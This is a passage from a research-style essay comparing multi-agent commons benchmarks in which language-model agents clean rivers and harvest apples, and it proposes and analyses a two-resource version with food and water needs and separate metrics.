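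But fewer agents did the work. Guo and colleagues measure this by the effective number of cleaners,

$$\frac{1}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_5^2}$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's cleaning. The result is 5 if all five clean equally and 1 if a single agent does everything. If one agent does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. This number fell over the trials for every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning the recipes.

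A fall could mean either a sensible division of labour or free-riding, and the total amount of cleaning helps distinguish the two. The Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B teams kept cleaning at a high rate, and their returns held steady or rose, which suggests specialisation. Claude's agents watched which tools the others used and chose complementary ones. Both GPT models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials.

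Free-riding can look like a good strategy to the agent doing it. In one trial with a GPT-6-Luna team, agent A ate 39 apples without cleaning anything, and noted that going straight for the orchard had worked well. Agent C cleared 49 cells and ate no apples. Each agent sees only its own score, so A had little reason to connect its harvest with C's work.

### One cooperator among four others

Guo and colleagues then formed a team of five agents, each run by a different model. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Claude's return was far lower than in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

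In OpenHarvest, Claude lost its advantage and earned about as much as its teammates. The mixed team stripped the orchard as fast as the weaker teams had. Claude still tried to eat apples when they were worth the most, but it stopped leaving any to regrow, writing in one note that "leaving apples there to regrow is futile."

The two games differ in whether free-riders can undo a cooperator's contribution. Eating apples doesn't affect how fast waste returns to the river, so free-riders can't undo a cleaner's work, and one agent that cleans fast enough can keep apples growing for all five. But when one agent spares an apple, the other four can still eat it. Suppose a patch has 20 apples that don't regrow, and each agent eats one every five steps. Five agents strip the patch in 20 steps. If one abstains, the other four take only 25.

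Regrowth doesn't change this much, as a simpler commons game shows. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a stock from which each of $n$ players takes a share of $1/(2n)$ per round by cooperating, or $1/n$ by defecting. If $c$ players cooperate, a share of $c/(2n)$ remains, and by their growth rule it can at most triple. The next stock is therefore at most

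$$\frac{3c}{2n} \times \text{the current stock}$$

The stock shrinks to nothing unless more than two-thirds of the players cooperate, which means at least four in a group of five. If only one player cooperates, the stock falls by at least 70% every round.

The incentives also differ. In Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagrams for GPT-6-Luna, defecting in OpenHarvest gave a higher reward than cooperating, however many others cooperated, so both greed and fear were present. OpenCleanup had greed but no fear, because a lone cooperator got a higher reward than any player did when all five defected, since somebody has to clean before anyone can eat.

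This casts some doubt on the label "cooperator". An agent that cared only about its own score could also have cleaned a river the others neglected and grabbed apples in an orchard about to be stripped, and Claude's instructions gave it no goal beyond its own score. To show that Claude made a sacrifice, we would need to compare its return with what it would have earned in the same team by cleaning less, rather than with its return among copies of itself.

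### No talk and little punishment

Neither game lets agents talk, and OpenCleanup has no means of punishment. In OpenHarvest, agents can fire a short beam that sends a rival back to a starting point and briefly freezes it, without losing points themselves. In principle this could save the orchard, as tagging did in the Commons Game, but the beam covers only the cell in front of the agent, the one beyond it, and the two beside the first. The language models also had only five trials to learn to use it, rather than thousands of training episodes. A Claude agent in a mixed team reported that zapping the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it.

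A single agent may have more influence when it can speak, as in GovSim's fishery. *Social Priors* (2026) found that replacing one of the five agents there with a more prosocial or antisocial one changed the group's outcome. Guo and colleagues name communication as a next step, and with it an agent that knows how a patch regrows could at least propose a limit on harvesting.

There are 60 million rule sets, but each model was tested on only three per game. All eight models were tested on the same three, which makes the comparison fairer, but the ranking might not hold under other rules. The models' settings also differed. For instance, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran without extended reasoning because it tended to overthink.

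OpenHarvest has apples of several colours but only one objective, so an agent never needs to eat more than one colour. The extra colours only make the rules harder to learn.

### Models that write the policy

A language model can also play these games by writing a program instead of choosing every move. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had models write one Python policy for Gathering and another for Clean Up. Ten agents ran the same program, which could read the complete state of the game. The model revised its code three times, each time after seeing the results.

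The model saw only the average reward in one condition, while in the other it also saw efficiency, equality and sustainability, defined as in the Commons Game, and a measure of peace. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the additional metrics raised efficiency in Clean Up from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality from 0.13 to 0.54. They made almost no difference in Gathering. Gallego explains that in Clean Up, too few cleaners and too many can produce the same reward, although they require opposite corrections. Low sustainability indicates too few cleaners, and low equality indicates too many. The explanation is plausible, but each condition had only three runs, and their efficiency ranges in Clean Up overlapped (1.16 to 2.57 and 1.44 to 3.49).

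The model had instructions to maximise reward per agent in both conditions, so the metrics were diagnostic information, not objectives. Gallego (2026) changed the objective in a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper functions given to the policy-writing model, with the goal of raising either the group's total return or the return of the worst-off agent. The table shows averages for Clean Up with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the policy writer and two runs for each goal.

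| Goal | Efficiency | Equality | Return of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed starting point | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Group's total return | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Return of the worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

The worst-off agent could end below zero because each cleaning shot costs one point in this version. When the goal was the total, the programs made some agents permanent cleaners. When it was the worst-off agent, most of them rotated the duty. With ten agents and shifts of 50 steps, agent $i$ cleans at step $t$ if

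$$\left(i + \lfloor t/50 \rfloor\right) \bmod 10 < 3$$

Agents 0, 1 and 2 clean first, then agents 9, 0 and 1, and so on. Each agent cleans for 300 of the 1,000 steps. Sharing the cleaning equally barely reduced efficiency with Gemini as the policy writer, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6, efficiency fell from 3.12 to 2.57.

The OpenCleanup teams lacked this kind of rotation, but the comparison is not fair. As Gallego points out, one program controls all ten agents, so their task is joint scheduling and no agent can decide to skip its turn. The program also knows the rules and sees the whole map. In OpenCleanup, five copies of a model each decide for themselves from a partial view, and an agent that takes its shift cannot be sure the next agent will take its own.

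Giving each player its own program restores the dilemma. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) turned strategies that models wrote in plain language into code that cooperates or defects. Willis and colleagues extended the approach to groups of up to 256 players, instructing the models to write either selfish or collective strategies. They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and welfare ended up low.

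## What the benchmarks share, and a Commons Game with two resources and two needs

None of the benchmarks covered so far both gives several agents a stock they can exhaust and scores each of their needs separately. The table compares nine of them. "Single" means each agent learns from or pursues one number, and "vector" means it has a separate score for each objective.

| Benchmark | Agents | Shared stock that regrows | Resource types | Reward | Unfamiliar partners | Measures | Check for a dilemma |
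|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Game | 12 | Yes, can run out | 1 | Single | No | Efficiency, equality, sustainability, peace | Schelling diagram |
| Clean Up | 5 | Yes, if agents clean | 1 | Single | No | Efficiency, equality, waste cleaned | Schelling diagram |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 24 | Yes, can't run out | 5 | Single | No | Berries eaten, leading colour's share | Controls without free-riding |
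| Melting Pot | 2 to 16 | In some games | 1 or more | Single | Yes | Focal players' average return | Later, for three games |
| SocialJax | 2 or more | In some games | 1 or more | Single | Only in the diagrams | Return, one measure of cooperation per game | Schelling diagrams |
| MOMAland | 2 or more | No | 1 or more | Vector | No | Score per objective, utility | One traffic network |
| Pihlakas's gridworlds | 1 or 2 | Only for a lone agent | Up to 4 | Vector | No | Score per objective | Rules only |
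| GovSim | 5 | Yes, can run out | 1 | Single | One newcomer | Survival, efficiency, equality, over-usage | Rules only |
| OpenSocialJax | 5 | Yes | 5 | Single | Mixed teams | Return, rules learned, division of work | Schelling diagrams for one model |

No row has both vector rewards and unfamiliar partners. A less well-known benchmark may combine all these features, but none of these nine does.

Pihlakas's gridworlds come closest to the resources and needs of a two-resource commons. They include food that regrows, an agent that needs both food and water, and two agents that share, but each of these features is in a different environment. All the environments run on the same software, and users can combine features by switching them on and off, so much of the code for a two-resource commons may already exist.

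### Dilemmas that fail the test

The last column of the table matters because designers can misjudge the incentives in their own games. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested three Melting Pot games. Its definition of a dilemma is stricter than the one Hughes and colleagues use, because each additional cooperator must increase the group's total return. Commons Harvest and Clean Up met this definition, but Externality Mushrooms did not.

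As in SocialJax's version, red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give two points shared by everyone. Even a selfish agent does better by eating green, although red looks like the selfish choice. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gets a share of the points later, when others eat the new ones. The group earned most with one defector among four cooperators.

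Agents that started training in a full group never discovered this and ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. Agents did learn it when the researchers started with one agent, which gets both points from a green mushroom, and then added the others one at a time, so the apparent selfishness was a failure to learn. The result may not carry over to SocialJax, where mushrooms regrow under different rules and Guo and colleagues did find fear.

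InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, had a similar problem. Companies can pay to reduce the risk for everyone. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* that under the default settings, the outcome hardly changed even when investors cared about almost nothing except companies' environmental scores. In a dilemma, such a strong concern for the common good should have changed the outcome.

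The researchers traced the problem to how much each dollar of spending reduces the risk. Nobody should pay if the effect is very weak, while a selfish company will pay to protect itself if the effect is very strong. In a simplified version of the game, they proved that a dilemma exists between these extremes. In the full simulation, they had to make spending 70 times as effective before concern for the climate increased total wealth.

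Regrowth rates probably work the same way in a commons. Agents have no reason to leave apples uneaten if the apples return almost at once or never return within an episode. The number of agents matters too, as Willis and colleagues found in Commons Harvest, where groups of two to four kept the apples growing and groups of five to seven ate them all. Designers of a two-resource game need to check both regrowth rate and group size for each resource.

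### Food patches and water patches

A two-resource Commons Game could keep most of the 2017 rules. The grid would have patches of food and patches of water, far enough apart that an agent can't harvest both at once. An empty site of type $k$ (food or water) grows a new item with probability

$$p_k(n_k), \qquad p_k(0) = 0$$

where $n_k$ is the number of items of the same type within two squares. A stripped water patch therefore stays dry, however much food grows beside it. Because each resource has its own function $p_k$, designers can make water return quickly and food slowly, or the reverse.

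Each agent gets a reward vector with one entry for food and one for water. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses vector rewards, to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. At the end of an episode, a utility function turns the agent's totals into one number. The agent's observations must include its totals so far, so that its actions can depend on which need is still unmet.

It would be best to leave out the time-out beam at first, so that agents can't keep the stock healthy by tagging each other instead of harvesting less. Designers could add the beam later as a separate condition.

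### The same harvests under three scoring rules

This constructed example has two agents, each of which can be restrained or greedy. The first number in each pair is food and the second is water.

| This agent | Partner | This agent's harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | Restrained | (3, 3) |
| Greedy | Restrained | (7, 1) |
| Restrained | Greedy | (1, 2) |
| Greedy | Greedy | (2, 2) |

The greedy agent spends nearly all its time at the food patches when its partner holds back. The next table shows these harvests scored in three ways. The first adds food and water, the second uses the smaller of the two amounts, and the third adds them but counts no more than three units of each.

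| Scoring rule | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Smaller amount | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Sum, each need capped at 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 1 |

With the plain sum, the agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the other two rules, the greed motive disappears because seven units of food can't make up for a lack of water, but the fear motive remains because an agent with a greedy partner does better by being greedy too. These two games are therefore Stag Hunts in the sense that mutual restraint and mutual greed are both equilibria.

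An agent that needs both food and water would still learn to be greedy, but in a different way. The harvests in the table don't show this because they come from fixed policies, and the greedy policy suits an agent that adds up its food and water. Suppose an agent that needs both can also take (4, 4) from a restrained partner, leaving the partner with (1, 1), while two greedy agents still get (2, 2) each. Its harvest still sums to 8, but the smaller amount is now 4 instead of 1.

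| Greedy agent takes (4, 4) | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller amount | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum, each need capped at 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

When only the smaller of the two amounts counts, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again, because the need for balance removes the reason to hoard food but not the reason to take more of both resources. The cap removes the reason to be greedy more reliably, since two restrained agents already get the highest possible score of 6 and no greedy policy can beat it.

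This only works if there is enough for everyone. Suppose regrowth is slower, so restrained agents get (2, 2) each but still need three units of each resource. A greedy agent takes (3, 3) and leaves its partner (0, 1), and two greedy agents get (1, 1) each.

| Slower regrowth | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller amount | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum, each need capped at 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

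Both rules now produce a Prisoner's Dilemma. In general, if $N$ agents each need $c_k$ units of resource $k$, and careful harvesting yields $Y_k$ units per episode, a cap rules out greed when

$$N c_k \leq Y_k \quad \text{for both resources}$$

A shortage of one resource is enough to make the agents greedy again. If food is plentiful but water is short, they can compete over water alone, and a metric that adds food and water together may not show this competition.

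### How strong is the dilemma?

Greed and fear give the size of each temptation in points, so they are hard to compare between games. Two other measures avoid this problem in different ways. The price of anarchy, which Duque and colleagues use, is

$$\frac{\text{highest possible total for the group}}{\text{total in the worst equilibrium}}$$

The self-interest level, defined in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), is instead the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation is still its best choice whatever the others do. Each agent divides the rest equally among its partners, as in the reward exchange that SocialJax uses.

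In the original example with the plain sum, suppose each agent keeps a share $s$. With a restrained partner, a restrained agent gets 6, and a greedy one gets

$$8s + 3(1-s) = 3 + 5s$$

With a restrained partner, restraint is better when $s$ is below 0.6. With a greedy partner, restraint gives $3s + 8(1-s)$ and greed gives 4, so restraint is better when $s$ is below 0.8. Both conditions must hold, so the self-interest level is 0.6, and each agent has to give away 40% of its reward.

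| Scoring rule (original harvests) | Best total | Total if both are greedy | Price of anarchy | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Smaller amount | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | None |
| Sum, each need capped at 3 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | None |

The price of anarchy is the same in all three games, so it doesn't reflect the change from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt. These figures cover only equilibria in which agents don't randomise. If agents can randomise, the second game has a worse equilibrium in which each agent is restrained a third of the time. Its price of anarchy then rises to 1.8, which would make the game without greed appear to be the harder one.

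A high price of anarchy doesn't prove that interests conflict, either. If two agents get two points each for both choosing left, one each for both choosing right, and nothing otherwise, the price of anarchy is at least 2, even though their payoffs are always identical. The measure also depends on where zero is on the scoring scale. In the summed game, giving every agent ten extra points regardless of its actions would lower the price of anarchy from 1.5 to 1.14 without changing anyone's incentives. If agents lose points for unmet needs and can't score above zero, the best total may be 0, and the ratio is then 0 however bad the worst equilibrium is.

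The self-interest level doesn't change when every payoff rises by the same amount, but it doesn't exist for two of the three games. In the game where the smaller amount counts, two greedy agents get two points each. If only one of them shows restraint, both get one point. The total falls from 4 to 2, so no way of sharing the points can make restraint by one agent worthwhile. The capped game has the same problem, because restraint by one agent lowers the total from 8 to 7.

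Many Stag Hunts do have a self-interest level. For example, it is two-thirds when R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, where a lone cooperator raises the total reward from 2 to 3. Willis and colleagues exclude games in which cooperating can reduce the total. They argue that these games combine a social dilemma with a coordination problem, and that agents may need to agree on a plan as well as share rewards. The missing value is therefore informative, but it can't be used to rank a two-resource game against the original Commons Game.

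Reward exchange also assumes that agents can transfer something they all value equally. That makes sense for points, but an agent can't hand over part of its utility when that is the smaller of its food and water amounts. Agents could instead trade the food and water themselves, which would change the total utility rather than only redistribute it. If agents with (7, 1) and (1, 2) each give 40% of both resources to the other, they end up with (4.6, 1.4) and (3.4, 1.6), and their total utility rises from 2 to 3.

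### Estimates from trained agents

In their 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level of grid-world games by training agents. They started with selfish agents and gradually made them share more, until the group did about as well as under the best setting.

| Game, seven agents | Self-interest level | Value of an agent's own apple relative to another's |
|---|---|---|
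| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | At least 2.5 times |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | At least 2 times |

An agent that kept 29% of its reward in Commons Harvest received about 12% of each partner's reward. The group's average return was 540 when agents kept 29% and 295 when they kept 33%. The boundary in Clean Up is less clear. Agents earned 4,173 as a group when they kept 29% and 4,613 when they kept 25%. The p-value for this difference was 0.06, below the researchers' threshold of 0.1. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, the estimate for Clean Up would have been the same as for Commons Harvest.

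SocialJax gives similar results for Clean Up, where groups earned most when agents valued their own apples twice as much as others'. The results for Harvest differ. Guo and colleagues found that in *Harvest: Open*, agents needed a fully common reward to come within 5% of the best return. The maps and training methods differed, so the measured self-interest level depends on the learners as well as the game.

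The level also tends to fall as groups grow. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for several players, a defector gains one point and a cooperator gives three points, divided among the others. With $n$ players, the level is

$$\frac{3}{3 + (n-1)}$$

This is 0.75 for two players, 0.6 for three and 0.21 for twelve. A low value for a large group doesn't necessarily mean the game is unusually harsh, so games should be compared with the same number of players.

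If each player's cooperation instead benefits only one neighbour, players can keep 75% of their rewards however large the group is, as long as they share with the right neighbour. Willis and colleagues developed a general version of the measure for such cases. This version would suit a map where some agents live near the food and others near the water, because sharing equally with everyone would send rewards to agents that have little effect on the giver.

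### Equality when agents need two things

Most metrics for the Commons Game are defined for agents whose return is a single number. When agents have two needs, the same formula can give opposite results depending on which inputs researchers choose. The table applies the 2017 equality formula to three pairs of agents.

| Harvests | Equality of sums | Equality of food | Equality of water | Smaller amounts |
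|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| (5, 5) and (5, 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 and 5 |
| (9, 9) and (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9 and 1 |

Adding food and water together makes the first pair look perfectly equal, although one agent has nothing to drink and the other has nothing to eat. For food alone, the gap and the total are both 10, so equality is 1 − 10/(2 × 10) = 0.5, the lowest possible value for two agents.

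Equality per resource isn't always the right measure, however. If the first agent wants only food and the second only water, it is ideal for the first to have all the food and the second all the water. If both agents need both resources but can trade, the same division may simply show that they have specialised and haven't traded yet. Researchers should therefore also report the equality of utilities, using each agent's own utility function.

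The formula also fails here when both utilities are zero, as for the smaller amounts in the first row, because it divides by zero. Penalties for unmet needs can also make utilities negative. For utilities of −1 and −3, the formula gives an equality of 1.25, above its supposed maximum of 1. In such cases, it is better to report the utility of the worst-off agent and the size of its largest unmet need.

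Efficiency also needs a separate value for each resource. The first two pairs in the table each collect ten units of food and ten of water, so efficiency alone can't distinguish them. But separate values would show if a group had stopped collecting water.

The simplest way to measure sustainability is to record the stock of each resource at regular intervals and the step at which any patch died. An average over both resources could stay high while the water was running out. The 2017 formula, which is based on when agents eat, would not show this either.

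### Testing the two-resource game

The first test should be a lone agent on the full map, because a group can't learn restraint if its members can't learn how food and water regrow. In experiments by Willis and colleagues, one agent in Commons Harvest collected more than seven agents did together, even after the seven had learned to cooperate. The seven could have matched it by leaving all the harvesting to one agent, so a lone agent's result is a useful minimum for what a group could achieve, though on a large map a group should be able to do better.

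Next come controls that remove one source of difficulty at a time:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Food only, then water only | Whether each resource alone creates a dilemma |
| Both resources, one plain sum | The effect of a second resource without a second need |
| Both needs, stocks that never run out | Whether agents can learn to balance their needs |
| Both needs, common reward | Whether aligned interests improve the result |

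If agents fail to meet both needs even when neither resource runs out, greed can't be the main reason. The common reward has to be the sum of the agents' utilities, because a reward based on the group's total food and water would be the same for a pair with (10, 0) and (0, 10) as for a pair with (5, 5) each.

If a common reward brings no improvement, the game may have no dilemma, as in Externality Mushrooms, or the learning algorithm may have failed. In InvestESG, Duque and colleagues found that agents trained on everyone's summed rewards no longer found the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. Advantage Alignment, a method that also accounts for how an agent's actions affect the others, did find it in larger groups. Researchers should try more than one algorithm before deciding that a game has no dilemma.

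Each utility function then needs its own Schelling diagram. As the (4, 4) example shows, researchers can't draw one diagram from existing agents and rescore it. They have to train new defectors that have information about their needs and have had the chance to exploit restrained partners. Such differences in training may explain why Willis and colleagues found that defecting always paid in Commons Harvest, whereas SocialJax showed only fear in *Harvest: Open*. The defectors in the 2025 experiments had first learned to harvest alone, so they had at least seen a healthy map. Plotting food and water separately alongside utility would also show which resource the defectors take.

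Tests with unfamiliar partners can follow Melting Pot, but the partners should differ in their needs as well as in their willingness to cooperate. For example, an agent that has always played with partners that need both resources might meet one that needs only water. A good response would be to leave that partner more water and collect more food, but an agent that had only memorised a fair quota would not adjust.

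The regrowth rules should also change between training and testing. If food always returned slowly in training, agents may have learned to spare anything that looks like food. Swapping the two regrowth rates would show whether they had. Designers should swap the colours too, since Köster and colleagues found that a brighter colour could determine which berry agents planted.

Finally, researchers should choose the utility functions before training, and they should publish each agent's food and water totals. Others can then check the scores and recalculate them with different utility functions, but they can't tell from the totals how the agents would have behaved if trained on those functions.

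### The case against a second resource

The strongest reason to keep the original game is that every new rule adds another possible explanation for a result. If agents empty the water patches, they may be greedy, may not have learned how water regrows, or may have moved there because the food ran out. This problem arose in practice with Externality Mushrooms, which has four types of mushroom. Researchers found out who gained from eating each type only after training agents in several ways. Pihlakas recommends starting with the simplest environment that shows the behaviour of interest and adding complexity later.

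Learning also becomes harder. If utility is the smaller of food and water, an agent's first item is worth nothing until it finds one of the other type. After that, only collecting more of the scarcer resource adds utility. In a group, an agent must also work out whether its water ran short because of its own choices or another agent's. Separate scores show what happened to each resource, but not which of the agent's earlier actions caused the shortage.

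Researchers can also choose the scoring rule. The original harvests in the example formed a Prisoner's Dilemma under one rule and a Stag Hunt under two others, so someone who wanted to report cooperative agents could pick the rule after seeing the results. A single count of apples gives them less opportunity to do this, though it also reflects a choice about what matters.

These objections justify careful controls, but the original game isn't an adequate substitute. With one resource, researchers can't study several problems that people who share land and water face together. They can't see whether agents shift their harvesting from a depleted stock to a healthy one, or whether a group that looks well fed is short of water. They also can't test whether a limit on each need protects the stock, or only does so while there is enough for everyone.

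A reasonable compromise is to add one resource and one need, and to keep the one-resource game as a setting in the same software. Researchers could then make the same change in both versions, such as adding agents or slowing regrowth. If results with one resource predict the results with two, the second resource adds only complexity, and the simpler game is the better benchmark.
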